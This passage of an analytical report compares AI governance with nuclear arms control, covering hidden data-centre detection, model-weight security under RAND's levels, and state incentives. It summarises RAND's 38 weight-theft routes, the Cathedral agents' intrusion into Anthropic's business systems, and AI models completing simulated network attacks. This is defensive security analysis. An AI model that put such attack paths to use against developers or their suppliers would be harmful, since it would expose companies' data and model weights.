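If each stage misses 5% of violations, β is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If collection misses 30% and the other stages still miss 5% each, β rises to 43%. Halving the misses in collection would then cut β to 31%, while eliminating them in one of the other stages would cut it only to 40%. The method helps an agency decide what to improve, but it requires estimating five numbers instead of one. Listner and colleagues use the same formula for false alarms, which probably overstates their rate, because a good analyst will correct some of the collectors'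 mistakes.

The Bayesian method starts with a prior, the probability that a hidden site exists before any evidence is considered, and revises it with each clue. The IAEA's catalogue of nuclear processes lists the signs each one is likely to produce. Experts must also estimate how often the same signs would appear in a country with nothing to hide.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability of a country having a hidden site is 5%, and that a search has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if there is one and a 10% chance if there isn't. Among 1,000 such countries, 50 would have a hidden site, and the search would raise an alarm about 40 of them. It would also raise an alarm about 95 of the 950 countries without one. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

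If a second, independent search of the same quality also produced an alarm, that figure would rise to 77%. An inspectorate that accused countries only after two alarms would wrongly accuse 1% of innocent countries instead of 10%, but it would miss 36% of hidden sites instead of 20%. It would do better if the second check were more reliable than the first. Baker compares this to testing for a disease, where doctors can cheaply test many people's samples together and then retest individuals more carefully. For nuclear sites, the more careful test is usually an inspection.

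How often an alarm is true depends heavily on the prior. A single alarm would be true only about 7% of the time with a prior of 1%, but 67% of the time with a prior of 20%. Listner and colleagues note that an inspectorate would have to use the same prior for every state to avoid discrimination, although this "hardly reflects reality".

The remaining method is to count past cases and divide the number of undetected violations by the total. This requires no guesses from experts, but there have been few violations to count, and the count omits any that are still secret.

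### What the nuclear record can support

Baker reviewed the record for three kinds of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans. The strongest widely used monitoring system for each kind has had no known major failure. For test bans, that system is a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The weapons treaties with extensive inspections have led to one allegation of a serious secret violation. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and made the accusation about five years after Russia began developing it. Five years later, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, so Baker tentatively judges the monitoring adequate.

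The strongest nonproliferation system combines a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under both (it denies wanting a weapon), and the IAEA found traces of its undeclared work. It is unclear how long the work had gone on by then.

The older safeguards did much worse. Besides the secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, the IAEA missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. Other governments discovered these programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. The older inspections occasionally succeeded, as in North Korea, where the first inspections revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

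There are too few cases to estimate β precisely by counting them. The older safeguards missed the secret facilities in all four countries that built them, so β would be 100%. The newer system detected its only known violator, so β would be 0%. But one detection is weak evidence, since a system that misses 95% of violations would still catch a single violator 5% of the time. The table gives the highest β consistent with detecting every violator, at 95% confidence.

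| Violations, all detected | Highest plausible β |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 29 | 10% |

Even six detections out of six, as with the North Korean tests, is consistent with a system that misses more than a third of violations. Confidence in the test-ban sensors is justified mainly because seismologists can calculate the smallest explosion a station will detect. There is no similar theory of how often a spy will hear about a secret building. The table also assumes that each violation is equally hard to detect, although a state that studied earlier failures would presumably be more careful.

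The record also reflects the work of intelligence agencies as much as inspectors. Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly because intelligence agencies had tipped it off. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Its own routine work didn't lead it to the sites in any of the four countries. An AI inspectorate that copied the IAEA's inspections but received no tips should expect to find much less.

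Some violations may also have gone undiscovered. Baker thinks there are probably few, because states usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence and prestige, which they gain only by letting others know. New leaders also sometimes reveal their predecessors' programmes. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. This argument is weaker for AI, because a state with a model that could break into its rivals' networks would have good reason to keep it secret. If the rivals knew, they would strengthen their defences.

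### How small a data centre can searchers find?

Nuclear inspectors can detect a secret enrichment plant from the tiny particles it releases, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research that leave a notable physical footprint. The search therefore has to rely on evidence from buildings, electricity use, business records and people.

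Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must keep known data centres within the rules, ensure new chips go only to known data centres, and find existing data centres that nobody has declared. If the second task succeeds, inspectors need to search for hidden data centres only when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach them afterwards.

They conclude that the search for undeclared data centres would be the first task to fail as violations become possible with smaller data centres. Inspectors could still monitor known chips just as well, and new chips would still come from a handful of factories. But a smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

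Sales and company records identify the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in the count cited earlier. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed only to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is still high, because a million chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days if each matched an H100.

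Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch AI had identified house only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it was looking only for large sites. Records of other purchases could help, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking the firms that supply data centres.

Satellite imagery becomes a reliable way to find undeclared data centres at around 10,000 H100s, because a data centre of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they usually stand beside very big buildings. A 10-megawatt data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small.

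The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one image-recognition program, written by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that if somebody is trying to hide a data centre, searchers cannot rule out the existence of even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

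Recognising data centres in a sample of images is also easier than searching a country for one. Suppose the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, and a country had 500,000 buildings large enough to check. The program would produce 500 false alarms, and there might be only one hidden data centre to find. As in the Bayesian example, most alarms would be false, and the searchers would need a second source of evidence before sending inspectors.

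### What satellite images have revealed

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious than Koopmanschap and Barten. It describes satellite images as good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown sites, because even very large data centres can look like generic industrial buildings. Both of its case studies start from a known address.

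The company Khazna is building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and images from that month are consistent with this. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna originally promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but later said it would complete the first phase in December 2026.

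The other is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The Federation reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Analysts also used the visible cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts; the published figure is 300.

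These cases show that images can expose a false or outdated declaration, which would be useful in any agreement. The power estimate is too rough for detailed accounting, since the top of its range is two and a half times the bottom. Images also cannot show which chips a data centre contains or what they are used for.

Analysts often find a site by other means and use images to confirm it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes searching text sources, such as building permits, when published images do not reveal a data centre. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some data centres will be so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable at 10 megawatts. Epoch AI was searching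 in the United States, where permits are often public.

### Searching through electricity records

A government can search for much smaller sites if it has access to electricity data. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that this helps much, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 H100s. Parshall (2026) is more optimistic in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, because a training cluster's power use is also unusually steady, while most businesses use much less at night.

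Parshall starts with a cluster of 16 H100s, which would draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, about as much as 20 American homes. That would be conspicuous in a house. In a sample of large buildings, fewer than 1% used electricity as steadily as a training cluster would. If that share held for all 492,000 American commercial buildings of similar size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. A model designed to represent the whole country gives an estimate of fewer than ten. The cost of a search depends heavily on the true number, but checking even 3,700 buildings is manageable.

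Power companies have already found hidden users of about this size. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro compared readings from different parts of its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

Some sites would not stand out in the electricity data, so Parshall also calculates how many random inspections would be needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of a secret project's sites within two years. The calculation is based on American buildings and assumes that each of the project's sites has 16 chips.

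| Size of the secret training run | Sites the project needs | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | About 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | About 270 |

A larger project takes fewer inspections to find because it has more sites and the inspectors only have to find one. On less favourable assumptions, finding the smallest project would take about 40,000 inspections. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year. All these estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, a project would move up the table, towards the row that requires the most inspections.

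Parshall's results apply where searchers can trust the electricity data. An American agency looking for a private company's secret cluster could trust that data, but foreign inspectors could not if the government they were checking also controlled the power company. Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism about small sites therefore still seems right for an agreement between rival states.

### Would a large secret project be found?

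The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, argues that countries that joined its proposed agreement would struggle to hide a large AI project. Such a project needs chips, buildings, electricity and skilled people, and inspectors could look for all of them. MIRI expects some chips to escape monitoring, but too few for a serious attempt at superintelligence.

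Combining several kinds of search is much more likely to reveal a large project than a small one. Suppose that searches of chip records, satellite images, electricity data and human sources each have a 50% chance of missing a large project. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is about 6%. For a smaller project that each search has an 80% chance of missing, the chance rises to about 41%.

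The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar case in Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

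If 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in the earlier count were hidden, that would be about 300,000 chips. At the speed of an H100, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. So the group's reassurance depends less on the search than on its estimate of how slowly a secret project would progress. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

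Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better searches alone would settle such disagreements. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty that government could accept, rather than a technical calculation. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

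A calculation supports Daley's reading. Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occurred each year and one was a secret test. Inspecting three at random would give a 3% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give 7%. If better seismology cut the number of unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would be 30% and 70%. Either side's number of inspections could look reasonable or useless, depending on how well other evidence narrowed the search.

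Daley applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. The access that reassures one side can also reveal the other's secrets, so states try to limit it. The limits leave some uncertainty, which opponents at home can use to demand more inspections. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence help inspectors detect violations, but also help them work out things they were never supposed to learn. These problems are linked, so "an improvement in one can worsen another". For example, a program that finds smaller data centres in satellite images might also reveal more about nearby military bases, and the state being watched might then allow less access on the ground.

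MIRI and Daley disagree more about politics than about detection. MIRI assumes that leaders who feared extinction would accept very intrusive inspections. Daley assumes that the two countries are still competing and that each wants only some warning of what the other is doing. MIRI's argument is convincing for very large projects in countries that actually open their records and buildings. In other cases, Daley's warning applies, because a search that finds nothing can't rule out a hidden site. In the Bayesian example, a search that raises no alarm reduces the probability of a hidden site from 5% to about 1.2%, and a government still has to decide whether that is low enough.

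The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they could not reliably detect them. An AI agreement could likewise leave out clusters of fewer than 10,000 H100s, but it would then miss some large training runs. In 100 days, a cluster just under that limit could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, around six times Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5.

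## Protecting model weights against theft

A developer that keeps its model weights private has to stop others from copying them. Nuclear operators face a similar problem, because a thief who takes enough plutonium no longer needs a reactor to make it. They have a formal method for judging whether a site could prevent such a theft, and in 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a rough equivalent for AI.

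### How analysts assess a nuclear site

An assessment starts from a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must withstand, including their numbers, equipment and skills. A national authority writes it, so the operator does not choose how serious a threat to prepare for. Analysts may add assumptions about the particular site. In *Summary of Analysis Methodology Results of the Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies (NUSAM)*, Snell, Rivers and Shull give the example of whether intruders could find the right container in a large, crowded vault.

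The analysts then trace the paths a thief could take through the site. Each path is a series of physical actions, such as climbing a fence and forcing a door, unlike the acquisition paths by which a state might obtain a weapon. Sensors along the path may raise an alarm, but an alarm helps only if the thief still needs more time to finish than the guards need to respond. The last sensor that gives the guards enough time is called the critical detection point.

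Suppose, with invented numbers, that guards need 5 minutes to respond and a thief has to pass three sensors:

| Sensor | Chance of an alarm | Time the thief still needs | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Building door | 80% | 7 minutes | Yes |
| Vault door | 90% | 3 minutes | No |

The guards arrive in time if either of the first two sensors raises an alarm, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%. If they defeat the thief 80% of the time, the site stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attempts. A perfect sensor on the vault door would not improve this figure, because its alarm would come too late. Putting the plutonium in containers that take another three minutes to open would give the guards time to respond to the vault alarm and raise the figure to 79%. If the guards took 8 minutes to respond, only the fence alarm would come early enough, and the figure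 would drop to 40%.

The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Snell and colleagues show that if a thief who gets past one sensor is more likely to get past the next, an analyst can safely rely only on the better sensor, which lowers the figure here from 90% to 80%. Software then searches for the path on which guards are least likely to arrive in time, since a well-informed thief would choose it.

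The inputs come partly from tests of real sensors, doors and guards, but two methods of playing out the same attack on a map gave very different estimates of whether the guards would win.

Insiders need separate treatment because an employee with a valid pass can get past the fence and through the building door without raising an alarm, so most of the table no longer applies. An insider who wants to sabotage a plant can also spread the work over weeks. Snell and colleagues describe equations for this case, which allow for coworkers who repair the damage because they think it was an accident.

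### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, standard security products |
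| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

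The report lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar kinds of hacking, such as running malicious code, stealing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights outside that system. Others exploit AI software or intercept signals from equipment. An attacker might also enter the building, tamper with a supplier's product, or bribe an employee.

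RAND warns that heavy spending against one group of attacks does not make up for a gap in defenses against another. Nuclear analysts look for the weakest path for the same reason. At the higher security levels, RAND calls for several independent layers of security so that one failure does not expose the weights: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of beating each of eight independent layers, the chance of beating them all would be about 0.4%. If a single administrator's account opened all eight, an attacker with a 50% chance of stealing that account would have a 50% chance of beating them all.

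The experts scored each attack by how likely it was to succeed in a single operation, so the scores understate the danger to a developer that faces many operations. RAND estimates that leading state groups can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year. If five of these targeted one developer and each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens.

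The attacker classes serve the same purpose as a design basis threat, but RAND leaves it to others to decide which class a model must withstand. A nuclear regulator makes that decision for the operator. An AI developer that makes the decision alone has a reason to choose a weak class, because it pays for the security while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

### How long a theft takes

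The nuclear timing rule applies well to model weights because they are a very large file. The time to copy it is its size divided by the speed at which data can leave. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so a thief with a connection of 10 billion bits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security team has a 2% chance each day of noticing the copying and then needs one day to stop it:

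| Outgoing speed (bits a second) | Time to copy the model | Chance of stopping the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 13 minutes | None |
| 100 million | 22 hours | None |
| 10 million | 9.3 days | 15% |
| 1 million | 93 days | 84% |

The team has a good chance of catching the thief on the slowest connection, even with poor detection, because the theft would have to go unnoticed for three months. This is why SL4 includes a hardware limit on connection speed, though the experts disagreed strongly about it. A connection of a million bits per second carries only about 125,000 characters of plain text per second, far too little for a popular service, and a faster connection would give a thief more ordinary traffic to hide in. The limit therefore suits unused weights in storage, or a model with few users, much better than a public chatbot.

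### What level developers have reached

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections aimed at criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, including controls on how fast data could leave its systems. It did not claim to stop the most capable states or insiders with privileged access. These protections roughly correspond to SL3, excluding the hardest insider cases.

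*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes from interviews and other input from 21 experts that data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Chinese state hackers have stayed inside important American networks undetected for months or years. In the example above, a thief who went unnoticed for a year could copy the model even over the slowest connection.

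IAPS considers model weights unusually defensible because nobody can memorise a terabyte of data or pass it on in conversation. It wants a security standard for AI data centres, which do not have one, and a system for companies and governments to share reports of attacks and near misses. Most AI companies do not have to report incidents, and OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023. More reporting would give AI analysts something like the test data that nuclear analysts use. Without such data, AI analysts' probability estimates remain mostly expert opinion.

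RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that it says operators could build with proven technology. The facilities would run finished models, not train new ones. The design divides the computers into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the rules for moving data between the parts work as intended.

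Such a data centre would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and trials. SL5 is still a plan, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The design does not cover model training, when a thief could also copy the weights.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic used. In RAND's terms this was an attack through a supplier, and SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer.

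The agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages among the exposed data. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also said nobody had reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

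Under the timing rule, the alarm came too late to protect the business data, because the agents had already obtained some of it. It may have come early enough to protect the weights, but the incident was a poor test of that. Cathedral wanted to demonstrate a weakness, whereas a thief would have used the stolen messages to look for the next step, perhaps by learning which engineers handled the weights. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many barriers remained between the agents and the weights.

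Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

### The recording device at OpenAI

The other case concerns an alleged insider. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. They concluded that someone had planted it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October.

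Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room but appeared near it on several dates in footage from cameras elsewhere in the office. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to the complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

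Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single charge of intercepting spoken communications, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

Any foreign government involvement is also disputed. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports alleged contacts with the Saudi royal family. The defence wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation might not be complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

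If the allegations are true, limits on outgoing data would have made no difference, because the target was spoken information. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's framework to the methods developers use to improve their models. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these methods, so the paper recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people or rooms hold all of it. At the higher security levels, this would disrupt ordinary research by isolating offices and restricting travel and remote work.

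The timing rule still applies to the device. If it only stored sound, whoever planted it had to come back for it, and OpenAI found it in time. If it also transmitted, it may already have sent out two days of executives' conversations.

The case also shows a difficulty with RAND's attacker classes. Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates, and SL3 should stop both. But a state could recruit an employee and supply equipment and expertise, combining an insider's access with the resources of a much higher class. A developer that plans for insiders and states separately could miss this combination.

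### Copies, faster attackers and public weights

Thieves steal model weights by copying them, so nothing goes missing from an inventory, and nobody can recall the copies. The defence has to stop the theft before the whole file has been transferred. A lack of detected thefts is also weak evidence that none occurred. If a theft had only a 30% chance of being noticed, a developer that had suffered one would have a 70% chance of not knowing about it. OpenAI's phrase "no indications" is therefore appropriately cautious.

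Software attackers also improve much faster than burglars do. On the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, a security team that received an early alarm and needed a day to remove an intruder could typically have stopped GPT-6 Astra, but the slightly newer GPT-6.2 Astra would typically have finished its attack before the team could remove it. RAND's feasibility scores describe attackers in 2024, so a developer that met SL3 then may need stronger protection to stop the same criminals now. A nuclear authority can revise its design basis threat every few years, but an AI authority would have to do so every few months or require developers to test their defences continually against the newest models.

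Even perfect security protects a model's capabilities only until others can get them elsewhere. Attackers can copy some of them through distillation, and open-weight models catch up within roughly three to seven months. RAND accepts that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. Before then, theft can do great harm. For example, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair their software, and a stolen copy could have ended that head start at once. The strongest protection should therefore go to the newest models, including those still in training or unreleased, and developers can relax it for each model as equally capable weights become public.

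## Why states accept or refuse limits

Guards, chip counts and inspections make a dangerous capability harder to obtain, but they do not determine whether a government wants it. Early forecasts of nuclear proliferation mostly ignored whether governments wanted the bomb, and they were badly wrong.

### The forecast of 1963

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud's 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk traces the warning to a secret study that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire the bomb by 1973, and that many others might follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

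| State on McNamara's list | What it did |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a weapon in 1964 |
| Israel | Built a weapon secretly in 1967 |
| India | Tested a "peaceful" device in 1974 |
| South Africa | Built six weapons after 1973, then gave them up |
| Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | Never built one |

Only two of the eight countries on the list had nuclear weapons by 1973, and only four ever built them. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list and were much poorer than Sweden or Japan, later built the bomb. Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto spoke of being willing to "eat grass or leaves" to get it.

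The chance that a state builds the bomb is the chance that it becomes able to, multiplied by the chance that an able state goes ahead. For the states on McNamara's list, all of which could probably have built the bomb in time, the second number turned out to be about a half. Many forecasters had in effect set it at 1 by assuming that any state able to build the bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey, for example, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, generalising from a handful of cases.

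The forecast also proved wrong partly because governments responded to the danger it described. Fear of a wave of new nuclear states pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into negotiating the NPT, and American protection gave West Germany, Japan and Australia less reason to want a bomb. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more states that it thought had both the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built them since then. Including states' motives in a forecast is therefore not enough, because other governments can change those motives.

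An AI analyst would repeat the 1963 mistake by assuming that every country with enough chips to train a leading model will train one. Some may be content to use an ally's model instead.

### Security, domestic politics and norms

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, is the best-known account of the demand for nuclear weapons. It gives three explanations and the policy that follows from each.

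One explanation is that a state seeks the bomb for security, because it faces a nuclear rival or a much stronger army and has no ally it can rely on for protection. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, India to China's and Pakistan to India's. If this explanation is right, the best way to prevent proliferation is to offer protection, as the United States did for South Korea and Taiwan while pressing them to end their weapons programs.

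Domestic politics is another explanation. Scientists may want budgets, officers may want the weapon and politicians may want a popular success, whether or not the country needs a bomb. Sagan argued that this explains India's 1974 test better than security does, since India had not rushed to respond to China's test ten years earlier. Outsiders who accept this view would try to strengthen the programme's domestic opponents, such as exporters who would suffer from sanctions.

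Norms are the third explanation. A government may seek or refuse nuclear weapons because of how owning them would reflect on the country. France around 1960 saw the bomb as the mark of a great power, but by the early 1990s Ukraine risked looking like an outlaw if it kept the Soviet weapons on its soil. Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring the bomb has done more to limit proliferation than alliances, export controls or sanctions. But he also notes that most members of the NPT see little military or political use in nuclear weapons, so the norm may not be why they refuse them.

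The explanations are hard to test because a single decision often fits several. Ukraine, for example, received both economic help and security assurances in return for giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Sagan warned that once a state has built the bomb, historians can nearly always find a threat that seems to explain the decision. An analyst can partly avoid this problem by writing down in advance what each explanation predicts and looking for cases where the predictions differ.

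### What changes when the technology pays

The security explanation fits the competition between the United States and China well. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could locate its rivals' missile submarines or block their retaliation, and would then no longer have to fear their nuclear weapons. A government that believes this will want to keep up, and neither the United States nor China has an ally strong enough to protect it. Smaller countries do have such allies, and could rely on an ally's models as they rely on its nuclear weapons, provided they trust the ally not to cut them off. The brief American export controls on two of Anthropic's models probably weakened that trust.

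More domestic groups have a stake in AI than had one in nuclear weapons, because AI has customers, investors and chip suppliers as well as scientists and military officers. Even within the American government, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries have differed over chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Some domestic pressure favours restraint. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), a Pakistani newspaper column, reports that China's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, though Mahmood doubts that any company will slow down alone.

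Norms against building powerful AI are weak so far. The nuclear taboo grew out of what people learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Robichaud hoped that caution about AI might take hold before a comparable disaster. For now, prestige mostly goes to the country that leads in AI. President Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

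AI also brings a motive that the bomb lacked. A nuclear arsenal costs money, while a leading AI model can earn it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect large numbers of AI agents to do the work of a skilled workforce, so that a country's wealth would depend partly on how many chips it has. A small model with made-up payoffs shows how much this matters. Two rival states each decide whether to hold back or go ahead, and the table gives the payoff to one of them:

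| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3p on average, and going ahead is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The state does better by holding back if p is more than 1/2, and inspections can help by raising p.

Going ahead may also bring an economic gain, g, whatever the rival does. The state should then hold back only if p is more than (1 + g) ÷ 2. If g is 0.5, it has to be more than 75% sure that its rival is holding back. If g is 1 or more, no amount of inspection is enough, because the state would go ahead even if it were certain that its rival was holding back.

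For most countries, g, which is what a state gains by training the most advanced models itself, is probably small, because a hospital or bank can get much of the benefit of AI by using a model that someone else trained. Most countries would therefore give up little under an agreement that restricts only the largest training runs. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, would give up far more because their companies compete to have the best model.

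### The bargain behind the treaty

Negotiators can offset what a state gives up by accepting limits if they reward restraint, as they did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections could get help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks "in good faith", with no deadline.

Members also wanted security, which came partly from their neighbours' promises and partly from alliances outside the treaty. The United States protected allies that did not acquire nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. Regional treaties, which raise p in the model above, added reassurance. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967 and bans nuclear weapons from the region.

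An earlier, more ambitious plan had failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards.

| | Baruch Plan (1946) | NPT (1968) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the sensitive plants | An international authority | Each state, with inspections |
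| Who keeps nuclear weapons | The United States, until controls are working; then nobody | Five states, with a promise to negotiate disarmament |
| How violators are punished | By the Security Council, with no veto | Not specified |
| Outcome | The Soviet Union refused | 191 parties today |

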